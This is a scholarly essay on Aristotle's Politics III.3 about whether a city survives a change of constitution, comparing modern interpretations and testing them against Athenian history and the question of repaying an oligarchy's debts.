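Joseph Chan draws the sharpest distinction, between Athens, which is a natural community, and democratic Athens, which is a work of art. Democratic Athens might then be new while the Athens that borrowed the money still exists, which would suit the lender. Hu (2020), in *The City as a Living Organism*, objects that for Aristotle there is no city without some particular form, just as there is no living body without a soul. That seems true, but it doesn't refute Chan's idea that Athens can outlast a constitution, because a lump of clay also always has some shape and survives when the potter gives it a new one.

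Hu takes the city to be a living substance in its own right. The legislator only brings out a form that was already potentially present in the earliest communities, much as semen does in Aristotle's account of how animals develop. Hu then has to explain why cities have different constitutions, so he distinguishes two levels of form. All cities share the form of a city, just as Socrates and Coriscus, Aristotle's example men, share the form of a human being. At the lower level, a democracy differs from an aristocracy as Socrates differs from Coriscus. A city's constitution therefore helps determine which city it is, but not whether it is a city.

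This fits Aristotle's conclusion that after a revolution there is still a city, but not the same one. But Coriscus never turns into Socrates. If a constitution is like the form that makes Coriscus different from other men, a revolution destroys one city and creates another. It is then odd that the new city keeps most of the old one's citizens, who correspond to an animal's limbs. Hu answers a related objection, that a citizen who leaves the city is still a human being, by noting that Aristotle thought the severed parts of some insects and plants could live on. But this makes the city an unusual sort of animal. Hu also cites Aristotle's rule that a substance can take on opposite qualities and remain the same individual, as when a pale man gets a tan. If oligarchy and democracy were qualities of that sort, Athens would survive the change, so Hu's argument requires them to be more fundamental.

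Other scholars say that nature supplies the material and people make the city. The encyclopedia attributes a version of this to Ernest Barker, Fred Miller and Trevor Saunders, who hold that the city arises from natural inclinations but remains unfinished until a lawgiver gives it a constitution. Leunissen separates a natural city, in which people live together to stay alive, from an "ethical city" that a lawgiver makes out of it so that its citizens can live well. She compares the first to the liver, which an animal can't live without, and the second to the kidneys, which Aristotle thought merely useful. On her account, a revolution might end the ethical city while the natural community survived. Panayides concludes that the city is more like an artefact than an organism.

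Chapter 3 gives this last group some support. Aristotle illustrates his argument with a chorus and a scale, both of which people make, and he expects the material of each to survive in a different arrangement. On his theory, the material of an animal's body does not survive in this way. A bridge built with the bricks of a demolished house is plainly a new thing, and perhaps a democracy that takes over the people of an oligarchy is too.

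But people also convert buildings without knocking them down. A chapel converted into a house has a new function and layout, but its owner would still say the building was three hundred years old. Even if cities are artefacts, then, a defender of Aristotle's argument has to show that a revolution is more like demolition than conversion. Citizens, unlike bricks, also have habits. In Book II, Aristotle warns against changing laws lightly because people obey them out of habit, which takes time to form. Hu uses this passage to argue that a city, unlike a craftsman's product, is not complete when the lawgiver has finished his work. Because habits form slowly, a democracy that replaces an oligarchy also begins with citizens whom the oligarchy trained.

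### "Above all"

Aristotle concludes only that one must look "above all" (Greek *malista*) to a city's constitution when calling it the same city. This is weaker than what the first six steps would imply if they were correct without qualification, which is that a change in the kind of constitution always makes the city a different one. Jowett translates *malista* as "chiefly" and Hu as "especially". Ellis leaves the word out, which makes the constitution sound like the only thing that counts.

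The qualifier could mean that the constitution counts most but that other things, such as a continuing people in a continuing place, also count. Or it could mean that the constitution determines whether a city is the same in the strictest sense of "city", while location may determine it in a looser sense, such as the built-up town. The second reading fits his earlier remark that the word has several senses. The first would give the lender some grounds for argument.

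Aristotle's argument needs some qualification in any case, because having the same kind of constitution can't be enough to make two cities the same city. Several comic choruses with the same form competed at each festival, and nobody thought they were one chorus. Athens and Argos were both democracies for much of the fifth century BC, but they were separate cities. Something else must distinguish them, and the obvious candidates are people and place, which he has just called a superficial test.

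Aristotle complicates his argument by adding that a city may be called by the same name or a new one, whether its inhabitants are the same or entirely different. After the Athenians captured Potidaea, in northern Greece, in the winter of 430/29 BC, they expelled its people and sent their own settlers, but the city kept its name. Aristotle is surely right that the name doesn't show whether it is the same city. A contract with "the Potidaeans" would not by itself show whether the new settlers owed anything under it.

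## Modern readings: a new individual, a new kind or a new way of life

Without the words "above all", Aristotle's conclusion would make any two cities with the same type of democracy, such as Athens and Argos, the same city. In 415 BC Athens sent a fleet against Syracuse, the most powerful Greek city in Sicily. Thucydides remarks that Syracuse was a hard enemy partly because it was already a democracy, so the Athenians could not win over some of its people by offering them one. If having the same constitution were enough to make two cities the same, Athens and Syracuse would have been one city even while they fought each other. The German-American philosopher Leo Strauss, in *The City and Man*, points out that Aristotle does not make a city's sameness depend on its constitution alone, because then there could be only one democratic city.

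If a different constitution is enough to make a different city, Athens ceased to exist in 404 BC, when a group of oligarchs known as the Thirty took over with Spartan help. When the democrats returned to power about a year later, in 403, either Athens came back or a third city replaced the city of the Thirty.

The Athenians don't seem to have thought that a change of constitution made Athens a new city. They named each year after a magistrate called the archon, and Xenophon says that they refused to use the name of the archon for 404/3 because an oligarchy had chosen him. They called it the year of "anarchy", meaning that it had no archon, but they kept it in the list as a shameful year in the same city's history. The *Constitution of the Athenians* counts eleven changes of constitution down to 403 and treats them all as happening to one people.

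Appealing to sameness in kind doesn't help, since the lender of the fifty talents can't learn from a resemblance who borrowed his money. A difference in kind doesn't cancel a debt either. A clerk who takes out a loan and then joins the army is now a different kind of worker, but he is still the man who borrowed. To find out what a particular city did last year, one has to trace that city through the year, whatever kind of city it was at the start or the end.

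Modern interpreters read Aristotle's argument in three main ways. Some think he means that a new constitution makes a new individual city. Some of his remarks suggest a second reading, that the city only becomes a different kind of city. Strauss and his followers think he is talking about what a city's people live for.

### A new individual

Fred Miller reads Aristotle more or less literally. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that for Aristotle a community stays the same over time only if it keeps the same constitution. He calls the constitution an organising principle inside the city and compares it to the soul of a living thing. Hu translates the key sentence in a similar way, writing that the city "is no longer the same" and adding "as the previous one" in brackets. Nothing in the Greek corresponds to the bracketed words, but they show that Hu is thinking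 of two cities, one before the change and one after.

The best evidence for this reading is Aristotle's own question, which is when a city is the same and when it is "not the same but different". He then compares a city to a river. When people call the Nile the same river as last year, they mean that there has been only one river all along, not that it looks the same. If Aristotle's answer is about the same thing as his question, it must be about individual cities.

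Miller's formula, taken alone, would make Athens and Syracuse one city if they shared a type of constitution. But he also describes a city as a compound of a constitution with a particular population in a given territory, so the two would remain distinct because different people in different places made them up. Aristotle similarly says in the *Metaphysics* that Callias and Socrates have the same form but are two men because each has his own flesh and bones.

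On this version, a city must keep the same kind of constitution to stay the same city, but its people and place also help determine whether it is the same. This raises little difficulty for the reading, since Aristotle only calls it superficial to look at people and place and nothing else.

The year of the Thirty is a more serious difficulty. In *On Generation and Corruption*, Aristotle says that when a thing's substance perishes, it can come back the same in kind but not in number. If water turns into air and the air turns back into water, the result is water again but not the same water. If cities follow this rule, the democracy of 403 was a third city, distinct from the democracy of 405. Yet the democrats who returned from exile believed they were recovering their city, not founding a new one.

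Miller may be able to avoid this problem. According to Hu, he argued in a 1995 book that communities are not organisms, so he need not treat the loss of a constitution as a death. People allow that some manufactured things can stop existing for a while, or at least be taken apart, and then resume. A tent packed away for the winter, for example, is the same tent in spring. But on this reading the Athenians under the Thirty, or at least the 3,000 with a share in citizenship, belonged to another city. A closer comparison is a tent whose canvas is sewn into a sail for the winter and then back into a tent. Some people will say it is the same tent, but nothing in chapter 3 shows what Aristotle would have said.

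### Only a new kind

These difficulties disappear if Aristotle means only that the city becomes a city of a different kind. On this reading, Athens was one city throughout, democratic in 405, oligarchic in 404 and democratic again from 403. Strauss does not accept this reading, but he gives the common-sense case for it when he says that it is surely better to say that the same France was first an absolute monarchy and later a democracy than that democratic France is a different country.

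The ambiguity of *eidos* gives this reading some support, especially since Aristotle sorts constitutions into kinds in the rest of Book III. The musical modes also fit this reading, because they are types rather than individual things.

Some further support for this reading comes from Johnson (2015), who says in *Philosophy and Politics in Aristotle's Politics* that cities have some features in common and that their constitutions differentiate them from one another. This is sensible as a claim about kinds of city, but it would be false of individual cities, since Athens and Syracuse were different cities with similar constitutions. Johnson is speaking of cities in general and not of revolutions. Still, if Johnson is right about the role of constitutions in the *Politics*, Aristotle may be classifying cities in chapter 3 rather than counting them.

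If Aristotle means only that the city becomes a new kind of city, his conclusion is nearly trivial. Everyone in the dispute over the loan already knew that a city with a new kind of constitution was, in that respect, a new kind of city. The lender would have agreed and still demanded repayment. Aristotle would hardly have needed the examples of a chorus and a scale, or a general principle about composites, to persuade them of it.

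Aristotle ends the chapter by saying that whether the city must meet its commitments is another matter. This remark is compatible with both the new-kind and the new-individual readings. A defender of the new-kind reading could argue that Aristotle makes it because a change of kind leaves the matter open, and he may. But he would have as good a reason to make it if he thought he had shown that the city was a new individual, since one individual can owe what another borrowed, as heirs do.

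The new-kind reading also implies that Aristotle changes the subject without warning. He uses the river and the generations of citizens to ask whether one thing has lasted, but then answers a question about types.

### What a city lives for

Strauss approaches the passage from politics instead of metaphysics. His approach is typical of political scientists if Lockwood is right that readings influenced by Strauss predominate among them, while philosophers prefer to reconstruct Aristotle's arguments. For Strauss, a city's form is more important than its matter because the form is directly connected with the city's end. He thinks we understand a city only when we know what sort of people have the most influence in it and what they are devoted to. On his reading, a city becomes another city when its constitution changes because the community then devotes itself to something radically different.

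Samad defends a similar view and quotes others who share it. Mary Nichols says that a city gets its continuity from an "enduring purpose" that the constitution supplies, and Michael Davis holds that political life is above all the conscious choice of a way of life. Samad also quotes Harry Jaffa, a student of Strauss, who says that the disagreements in Book II of the *Politics* are between observers of political life, while those in Book III are between people who want a share in it. Jaffa is not discussing the identity of cities there, but his remark explains why Strauss and Samad expect the answer in chapter 3 to matter to a citizen.

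Aristotle's description of the constitution as a city's way of life fits this reading. So does a passage in Book VII, where he says that people pursue happiness in different ways and by different means, and so make different ways of life and constitutions for themselves. In chapter 3 itself, Samad relies on Aristotle's example of the chorus. He thinks people call the tragic and the comic chorus different because one aims to make us cry and the other to make us laugh.

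Samad acknowledges a weakness in his case, which is that Aristotle never says any of this in chapter 3 and does not mention a city's purpose there. Aristotle says that a chorus or a scale counts as different because the form of its composition is different. He could easily have added that the two modes affect listeners differently, as he does in Book VIII, but here he mentions only that the notes are the same.

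Depew's view that every city has the same end, the good life, also counts against this reading. Strauss could answer, with some justification, that an oligarch's conception of the good life is so unlike a democrat's that it makes little difference whether we call them two ends or two versions of one.

A worse problem for the purpose reading is that a constitution can change while its purpose stays the same. In Book IV Aristotle says that kingship and aristocracy both aim to rest on virtue, and in Book V he says that tyranny, like oligarchy, has wealth as its end. Yet he counts these as four different constitutions. If a king who cared about virtue gave way to a few good men who cared about it too, the city would have a different kind of constitution with the same purpose. On the purpose reading it would still be the same city, but Chapter 3, as it stands, implies that it would be a different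 one.

Samad thinks that a new constitution makes a city a different city "in time", by changing the character of its inhabitants. He quotes Clifford Bates, who thinks the reverse, that a change in the inhabitants' character causes a change in the constitution.

On Samad's account, Athens was probably the same city throughout, because the Athenians of 404 had grown up under a democracy and the Thirty fell before they could have formed anybody's character. This is a welcome answer to the puzzle of the interrupted democracy, but it is not Aristotle's. He says that the city seems not to be the same when its constitution becomes different, and he does not require a generation to pass so that the new education can take effect. Samad's account would also make it hard for a lender collecting a debt a year after the revolution to tell which city he was dealing with.

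### The patriot and the partisan

Strauss connects his reading with two attitudes people take to their own city. The partisan thinks the city really exists only when it has the constitution he favours. Strauss attributes this attitude to the democrats at the start of the chapter, who said that the tyrant's contract was not an act of the city. The patriot thinks a change of constitution is superficial and leaves the city as it was. For him, a good citizen serves his city well under any constitution. Partisans call such a citizen a turncoat.

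Strauss's note at this point refers to passages about Theramenes, an Athenian politician who illustrates the contrast. Theramenes helped to set up an oligarchy in 411 BC and then helped to bring it down. In 404 he became one of the Thirty, but he soon fell out with the others over their violence. Their leader Critias compared him to a boot that fits either foot, and had him put to death. The *Constitution of the Athenians* defends him, saying that he supported every government as long as it kept to the law, and that a good citizen is able to take part in politics under any of them.

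According to Strauss, Aristotle thinks a revolution changes a city more than the patriot admits but less than the partisan claims. The city continues to exist, but it becomes another city in the most important respect. Strauss calls this the standpoint of a "partisan of excellence", someone who thinks that no change in a city could matter as much as a turn from nobility to baseness or the reverse.

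This attractive picture explains why Aristotle might have cared about the question, but it fits the chapter less well. The democrats deny only that the city made the contract, which doesn't commit them to denying that there was a city under the tyrant. Strauss says that they *imply* the stronger claim, but he does not show it. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle wrote the *Constitution of the Athenians* himself, but if it represents his own opinion of Theramenes, he had more sympathy with the patriot than Strauss's picture allows. In Strauss's favour, Aristotle says in chapter 4 of Book III that what makes a good citizen depends on the constitution, which a patriot would not say.

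Strauss also appeals to loyalty. A Fascist or Communist might claim to undermine the Constitution out of loyalty to the United States, because he believes the Constitution is bad for the American people. Strauss says nobody would recognise him as a loyal citizen. The loyalty demanded of a citizen is to the country as its constitution has formed it, not to the country apart from its constitution.

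That seems right about what countries demand, but it is a poor guide to whether a country survives a revolution. We understand the Communist who says he is loyal to the country and not to its Constitution only because we can think of the country without its Constitution. Similarly, a wife who says that she married a kind man and owes nothing to the brute he has become may be right about what she owes, but she is still talking about the same man.

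The same difficulty affects Strauss's main claim, that the city does not cease to be but becomes another city. If this is about an individual, it is hard to understand, since a thing cannot both continue to exist and be a different thing from the one it was. Strauss avoids a contradiction by adding "in a certain respect". He thinks the city becomes another as regards its end but remains the same as regards its obligations. But a thing that is different in one respect and the same in another has merely changed. So Strauss is closer to the new-kind reading than his language suggests. He adds a reason to think that this difference in kind matters more than any other, so the conclusion is at least not trivial.

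### The words that decide it

The new-individual reading fits the text best, though it needs the qualification "above all". The most important evidence is the placement of "in kind". Aristotle writes that the *constitution* becomes different in kind, but he says only that the city is not the same. If he had meant that the city was different only in kind, he could have moved or repeated the phrase, and in the *Topics* he carefully distinguishes sameness in number from sameness in kind. "Not the same" also repeats the words of his original question, which was about whether one city had lasted.

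Translations can make the conclusion look more tentative than it is. Jowett's version of Aristotle, in *The Complete Aristotle*, has "it may be supposed that the state is no longer the same", and Hu has "it might be held". Both omit the word "necessary". In the Greek, it would seem *necessary* that the city is not the same. Aristotle is cautious about the premises, as the later "if this is so" confirms, but he presents the conclusion as following from them. It would not follow from a purpose that slowly reshapes the citizens, which is another reason to prefer form to purpose here. The purpose reading may still be right about why Aristotle thought a constitution important enough to determine a city's identity.

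As Strauss says, "above all" then allows Athens and Syracuse to be two cities, because something besides the constitution can matter to a city's identity. It may also allow the Athens of 403 to count as the same city as the Athens of 405, since the people, the place and the kind of constitution were the same again, though one would have to set aside the rule about water and air.

The last sentence of the chapter counts against this reading. Aristotle asks there whether it is just to meet commitments "when the city changes to another constitution". In this phrase a single city goes through the change and comes out with a different constitution, as the patriot believes. Perhaps Aristotle has slipped back into ordinary speech, as an astronomer does when he mentions the sunrise. The phrase may also not imply that the city survives, since Aristotle says that water changes into air without meaning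 that the water is still there. But he chose this wording when he could have written that one city gives way to another.

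## How much constitutional change makes a different city

Aristotle's phrase "different in kind" implies that some changes of constitution leave a city the same, but chapter 3 gives no way of telling which. The changes he mentions there, from oligarchy or tyranny to democracy, are about as large as they could be. If a city merely merged two boards of treasurers, hardly anyone would call it a different city. To draw a line between these extremes, one has to rely on what he says about constitutions elsewhere in the *Politics*, in passages he wrote for other purposes.

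### The kinds of change in Book V

In the first chapter of Book V, Aristotle describes four things rebels may do. They may replace one constitution with another, such as democracy with oligarchy, or keep the constitution but take control of it. They may make an oligarchy more or less oligarchic, or a democracy more or less democratic. Or they may change only part of the constitution, as the people of Epidamnus did when they replaced their tribal leaders with a council.

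*Aristotle on Faction*, a study of Book V, says that constitutional change "is not always a change of constitutions". In *Aristotle's Theory of Regime Change*, Bates (2024) avoids the usual translation "revolution" for *metabolē*, Aristotle's general word for such changes, because many of them are much less drastic.

A city clearly gets a different kind of constitution when oligarchy replaces democracy, but not when only its rulers change. If one clique of oligarchs borrows money and a rival clique ousts them, the lender is still dealing with the same city.

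Changes of degree are harder to place, because democracy has several varieties. In one, Aristotle says, officials must own a modest amount of property. In another, every citizen can hold office but the law is supreme, and in the most extreme variety the assembly overrides the law by decree. Bates counts a move from one variety to another as a change of degree, which suggests that the city survives it. But Aristotle also says one could fairly object that rule by decree is not a constitution at all. If that were right, a city that gradually came to be ruled by decree would have no constitution to be a partnership in, and so might not be a city. It is hard to believe that Athens was not a city, yet the *Constitution of the Athenians* says that in its own day the people there managed everything by decrees and law courts.

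How much it matters to change one part of a constitution depends on the part. In one of Aristotle's Spartan examples, people said that King Pausanias had tried to abolish the ephors, who decided some of Sparta's most important business. Abolishing them would have changed only one office, but it might have changed who ran Sparta.

### Changing the laws

A city can also change its laws without changing its constitution. In Book IV, Aristotle says that a constitution organises the offices and determines who rules and what end the community pursues, whereas laws are the rules by which officials govern and deal with offenders.

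In Book II, chapter 8, Aristotle discusses changes in the law after criticising Hippodamus of Miletus, who had proposed honours for anyone who discovered something useful to the city. Aristotle fears that such honours would encourage people to propose abolishing laws, or the constitution, in the name of the public good. He mentions the two separately, so he presumably thinks that a city can abolish a law and keep its constitution. One of his examples is an old law at Cyme, under which a man was guilty of murder if his accuser produced enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Repealing it would have left every office as it was, and Cyme would have been the same city by any reasonable test.

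*Aristotle on Legal Change* (Poddighe 2019) argues that Aristotle favours changing a law when the benefit is large, and objects only when the benefit is too small to make up for weakening the habit of obedience. But it also points out that Aristotle thinks minor legal changes can upset a constitution. At Thurii, a Greek city in southern Italy, generals had to wait five years before they could be re-elected. Some young men who were popular with the soldiers wanted to repeal this law, and the councillors gave way because they thought the changes would stop there. More followed, and a few powerful families ended up in control. Because the law governed an office, repealing it also changed part of the constitution.

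A constitution can even change while every law stays the same, so reading a city's laws is not enough to tell whether it has a new constitution. Aristotle imagines a city that restricts office to people with a certain amount of property. The city prospers, property becomes many times more valuable, and eventually everyone qualifies. He also says that after a revolution the old laws often remain in force although the winners have the power.

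### Three possible tests

The definition of a constitution in Book IV mentions offices, the governing body and the end of the community. Each suggests a test of when a change of constitution makes a new city.

On a strict test, a change to any office is enough to make a different city. Aristotle supports this test when he says there are as many constitutions as ways of arranging the offices. He compares constitutions to species of animals, which differ if they have different kinds of mouths or ears. Readers of Jowett's translation may find the strict test natural, because Jowett leaves out the words "in kind". H. W. C. Davis also leaves them out of his summary of chapter 3, reprinted with that translation in *The Works of Aristotle*. In his summary, a new state comes into existence whenever the way of distributing political power changes.

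However, Aristotle tells a story in Book V that counts against the strict test. King Theopompus of Sparta limited the kings' power by introducing the ephors. When his wife asked whether he was ashamed to leave his sons less power than he had inherited, he answered that the power would last longer. Aristotle agrees, and says that Theopompus in a sense made the kingship greater. On the strict test, the reform would have made Sparta a different city, even though the kingship continued.

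On a middle test, a city becomes a new one when a different kind of people becomes sovereign, such as the poor instead of the rich. This fits Book III, chapter 6, where Aristotle emphasizes the sovereign office and explains that democracy and oligarchy differ because the people are supreme in one and the few in the other. It also fits the distinctions in Book V, because under this test a city stays the same when a new clique of the same kind takes over, and usually when a new minor office is created.

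On a loose test, a city becomes a different city only when its purpose changes. The test is loose only if "purpose" means what the community actually lives for. If it means the official aim of each type of constitution, such as liberty for a democracy and wealth for an oligarchy, nearly every revolution changes the city's purpose, and the test gives almost the same results as the middle test.

### The tests applied to Athens

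The eleven numbered changes in chapter 41 of the *Constitution of the Athenians* begin with the legendary Ion, who divided the people into tribes, and Theseus, who moved a little away from monarchy. Correa, in *The (not so violent) staseis and metabolai in the Aristotelian Athenaion Politeia*, notes that Draco, who first wrote down laws, comes next but has no number, probably because someone added him later. In the *Politics* Aristotle says that Draco made laws for a constitution that already existed, so he would not have made a new city by any of the three tests.

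Solon, the third on the list, is a harder case. He opened the law courts to all citizens, and the *Constitution of the Athenians* argues that whoever controls the courts' votes controls the constitution. In the *Politics*, however, Aristotle thinks Solon gave the people only as much power as they needed and later politicians gave them the rest.

The changes become much more frequent from 411 BC, when the Athenians, hoping for Persian money to fight Sparta, agreed to limit power to 5,000 citizens. But a council of Four Hundred ruled, and the Five Thousand existed only in name. About four months later, after a naval defeat, the Athenians deposed the Four Hundred and gave power to the Five Thousand, the men who could afford military equipment. Full democracy returned in 410. After Athens lost the war in 404, the Thirty took over. Exiled democrats defeated the Thirty in 403, and the Thirty's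 own side replaced them with a board of Ten. Democracy returned later that year.

| Change (number in chapter 41) | Strict: any office | Middle: sovereign body | Loose: purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peisistratus becomes tyrant, 6th century (4) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Cleisthenes' reforms, 508/7 (5) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The Areopagus, a council of former magistrates, gains influence after the Persian Wars (6) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
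| Ephialtes strips the Areopagus of most powers, 462/1 (7) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| The Four Hundred, 411 (8) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Five Thousand, 411 (no number) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Democracy restored, 410 (9) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Thirty, 404 (10) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The Ten replace the Thirty, 403 (no number) | Yes | No | No |
| Democracy restored, 403 (11) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

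The numbered changes don't match the results of the middle test. The ascendancy of the Areopagus is numbered, although Aristotle says in Book V only that the council's reputation seemed to tighten the constitution, which sounds like a change of degree. The takeover by the Five Thousand is not numbered, although their rule was close to what he calls constitutional government, in which those who possess arms are the citizens. It was a change by Aristotle's standard, even though the Five Thousand had been sovereign on paper all along, because what matters for him is who is actually in charge, and that had been the Four Hundred.

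By the middle test, Athens became a different city five times between 411 and 403, which makes six cities in all. If a city comes back when the same kind of constitution does, there were only three: a democracy, an oligarchy and the city of the Five Thousand. Both results are awkward, and the summer of 411 raises a harder problem. Thucydides reports that the Athenian sailors at Samos, who rejected the Four Hundred, held their own assembly, chose their own generals and said that the city had revolted from *them*. For a few months two bodies claimed to be sovereign, and the test can't determine which of them was Athens, or whether there were two cities.

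The loose test avoids most of this. Athens was at war with Sparta until 404, and the men who drew up the constitution of 411 wanted to spend the public revenue only on the war. The Thirty are a more doubtful case. They began moderately but later put at least 1,500 people to death, partly to get their property. Seizing property may have been the rulers' purpose, but it was hardly the purpose of the Athenians as a community.

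The strict test gives the same answer for every row of the table, so it can't distinguish the end of a democracy from the replacement of thirty oligarchs by ten. The middle test is the best of the three as an interpretation of Aristotle, even if its results for Athens are hard to accept.

### Gradual change

In most of the Athenian cases, one group took power from another at a known date. But Aristotle also describes constitutions that changed little by little. At Ambracia, in north-western Greece, the property qualification for office started small and eventually disappeared, because the Ambraciots thought there was little difference between a small qualification and none.

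In a hypothetical city, only people with at least 1,000 drachmas can hold office, and the assembly lowers the requirement by one drachma a year. This case is a problem for Aristotle's argument that a city changes identity when its constitution changes.

1. Lowering the qualification by one drachma never makes a city a different one.
2. If a city is the same from the first year to the second, and from the second to the third, it is the same from the first to the third, and so on.
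3. So after a thousand years the city is still the same.
4. But it began as an oligarchy and is now a democracy, so by the argument of chapter 3 it is a different city.

Thurii is not a real example of this problem. Repealing the law about generals made later changes easier, but a single one of those changes could still have handed the city to a few families. The prosperous city where everyone comes to qualify for office is a better example, since nobody there takes any step to change the constitution.

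Using the middle test to reject the first premise only moves the difficulty to the question of who counts as poor. If votes decide everything, one of the cuts must give the poor a majority for the first time, and on this test that cut makes a new city even if nobody notices. But which cut does so depends on who is poor, and there is no exact sum below which a person is poor.

It is better to accept that the boundary is vague. Aristotle says that a hooked or snub nose can still be a good nose, but that if its shape is exaggerated enough, it stops being a nose at all. Nobody could say exactly when this happens, but some shapes are plainly not noses. He also warns against the fallacy that if each part is little, the whole is little, and compares small breaches of the law to small expenses that use up a fortune. Similarly, no single small change to the constitution clearly makes a different city,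 but many such changes together may.

This reply removes the contradiction. Anyone who identifies a city by its people faces the same vagueness if foreigners replace them one family at a time, so the problem is not peculiar to Aristotle's view. But halfway through the thousand years there may be no answer to whether this is still the original city, and a lender who needs to know could not tell from the constitution.

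### One city with several constitutions

The other difficulty comes from Book V, where Aristotle mentions a democracy at Syracuse before the tyrant Gelon, then Gelon's tyranny, then a constitutional government that the people turned into a democracy after defeating the Athenians, and then the tyranny of Dionysius. He calls the place Syracuse throughout and never suggests he is discussing five cities.

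The best reply is that Book V usually describes a change in the constitution, not the city. Jowett's translation sometimes hides this. In chapter 9, he writes that if everyone's property became equal "the state must of necessity take another form", but in the Greek the *constitution* must be different. Aristotle has already said in Book III that a city's name doesn't settle whether it is the same city. "Syracuse" could refer to a place and its people, which can have one city after another.

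A passage in Book V even agrees with chapter 3. Aristotle says that the parts of a body must grow in proportion, and that if one part grows too much, in quality as well as size, the body may turn into another animal. He adds that a part of a city, such as the poor in a democracy, can also grow without anyone noticing.

So Book V doesn't contradict Book III, but it shows that Aristotle could write at length about revolutions while identifying cities by their place and people, the method he had called superficial. If a city ends when its constitution changes in kind, a statesman who preserves the constitution also saves the city, and one might expect Aristotle to say so in a book about preserving constitutions. He comes closest in chapter 9, where he says that living by the constitution is not slavery but safety. But there he is criticising democrats who think freedom means doing as they like,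 and he doesn't mention whether the city would still be the same one if its constitution changed.

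## Must a democracy pay an oligarchy's debts?

Aristotle does not say in chapter 3 whether a new city must repay the old one's debts, even when it is clear that one city has ended and another has begun. He sets that question aside in the chapter's last sentence and does not return to it in the surviving *Politics*.

### The verb in the last sentence

In the Greek text of the *Politics* (*Πολιτικά*), Aristotle says roughly that it is another discussion whether it is just to *dialuein* or not when the city changes to another constitution. The verb has no object, so translators have to supply one.

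*Dialuein* means to loosen or take apart. A dictionary on Scaife ATLAS, an online library of classical texts, lists uses such as breaking up an assembly, disbanding an army, ending a friendship, solving a difficulty and discharging a debt. Another dictionary on the site adds the dissolution of a state, which is presumably what Ellis meant by "dissolve the community".

Nothing in chapter 3 leads up to the question in Ellis's version, and Ellis added "the community", though Greeks did sometimes face that question. When the civil war at Athens ended in 403 BC, the terms given in the *Constitution of the Athenians* allowed supporters of the oligarchy to move to nearby Eleusis and govern themselves there, so the Athenians did dissolve part of their community.

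The opening of the chapter suggests a better object. Some people there do not want to *dialuein* their contracts, which Ellis's own translation renders as "refuse to fulfil their contracts". A reader who had just read that passage would supply the same object when the verb appears without one at the end of the chapter, as Jowett does with "engagements".

Greeks also used the verb for breaking off a treaty or an agreement, so Aristotle could conceivably be asking whether it is just to cancel commitments rather than to perform them. On either reading he is asking whether the commitments still bind, because he mentions both doing and not doing what the verb describes.

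Jowett's translation of Aristotle has "ought or ought not" where the Greek has *dikaion*, "just", and so loses a connection with the beginning of the chapter, where Aristotle discussed whether someone is *justly* a citizen. The opening lines also mention that new democracies disown many things besides contracts, so he is probably thinking of treaties and promises as well as loans.

### From a different city to no debt

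It is tempting to finish the argument for him, as follows.

1. The city that borrowed the fifty talents had an oligarchy.
2. The present city has a democracy.
3. When the constitution becomes different in kind, the city is no longer the same.
4. So the present city is not the city that borrowed.
5. Only the city that borrowed can owe the money.
6. So the present city does not owe it.

Aristotle argues for the third step, and the fourth follows from it. He never asserts the fifth.

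The fifth step sounds obvious because nobody but the borrower owes the money *as the borrower*. But that shows only that the present city doesn't owe it in that capacity. To conclude that the city owes nothing, the democrats need the stronger claim that nobody else can come to owe what a borrower owed, and any Athenian who spent time in the courts knew that this was false. In *Against Lacritus*, a speech that survives among those of the Athenian orator Demosthenes, the speaker has lent money to a man named Artemo for a voyage to the Black Sea and back. Artemo died before repaying it, so the lender sued Artemo's brother Lacritus, who was not the borrower but had taken possession of Artemo's property.

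The fifth step would also have had odd results at Athens. If a trader had lent money to the democracy in 405 BC, his claim would have lapsed when the Thirty took over in 404. When the democracy returned in 403, the claim would have revived if this was the same city as in 405, but not if it was a third city. It is hard to believe that a trader's right to his money could depend on which city it was. The fifth step would also let citizens get rid of their city's debts by voting for a year of oligarchy.

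Identity still matters, because it determines who has to justify their position. If the present city is the one that borrowed, the loan itself is a reason to pay, and the democrats need a reason not to. If it is a different city, the lender has to explain why this city, rather than any other, should repay him.

### Why Aristotle might have stopped there

Perhaps Aristotle thought that the debt did lapse and preferred not to say so. He opens the chapter with a quarrel about debts, and it would be strange to spend the rest of the chapter on the city's identity if identity had no bearing on the quarrel. He may have kept quiet because he had just answered one of the democrats' excuses and was reluctant to give them another. But if release simply followed from the change of city, there would be no separate question to discuss. We can't tell his opinion from his wording, since in chapter 11 he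 uses nearly the same phrase only to postpone a topic.

He may instead have thought that the answer depends on justice rather than identity. The word *dikaion* suggests this, as do some later passages in Book III. In chapter 10 he imagines the poor using their majority to divide up the property of the rich, and someone defending them by saying that the sovereign body decreed it. Aristotle asks what extreme injustice is, if not this. By the same reasoning, an assembly that voted to keep a lender's silver could hardly defend itself by pointing to the vote.

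It is less clear what standard Aristotle would have applied instead. In chapter 12 he says that justice in politics is the common advantage, which suggests asking what payment would do for the community. But the lender is a foreigner, and everyone in the city might be better off if it kept his money. Aristotle knew that foreigners could have claims. In chapter 9 he mentions that the Etruscans and Carthaginians had agreements about imports and treaties against wronging one another, although they shared no magistrates and were not fellow citizens. He doesn't explain there why such agreements bind, and a full answer to the lender would need that explanation.

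Aristotle may also have been correcting people who infer "it is just for this city not to pay" from "this is not the city that borrowed". That inference reverses the mistake of Cleisthenes' critics, who inferred "he is not a citizen" from "he ought not to be a citizen". The democrats at the start of the chapter had not quite made the first inference, since they never said that the city had become a different one. Aristotle may have been thinking more of his own students, who had just heard him argue that it had.

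These last two explanations are compatible, and they fit the text better than the idea that Aristotle privately favoured releasing the city from the debt. Both leave open whether the lender will be able to collect.

### Reasons to pay that do not depend on identity

Even if the present city is not the borrower, the lender can argue that it should pay. The strength of his arguments depends partly on how the oligarchs spent the money. Suppose they spent twenty of the fifty talents on the harbour and thirty on mercenaries to protect themselves.

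The lender can point out that the democrats now use the harbour. In the Greek, they complained that the tyrant had *received* the money, so they seem to agree that it matters who benefited from it. This argument supports repaying twenty talents at most, and perhaps less, since the democrats never asked for the work and might have accepted something cheaper.

An argument from inheritance might get him all fifty. Artemo's lender sued Lacritus because Lacritus held the estate, whether or not any of the borrowed money was still in it. A democracy similarly takes over the land, taxes and harbour dues from which the oligarchs would have repaid the loan. But this property may have belonged to the citizens all along. A man who gets his house back from squatters has not inherited it from them, and he doesn't owe what they borrowed while living there.

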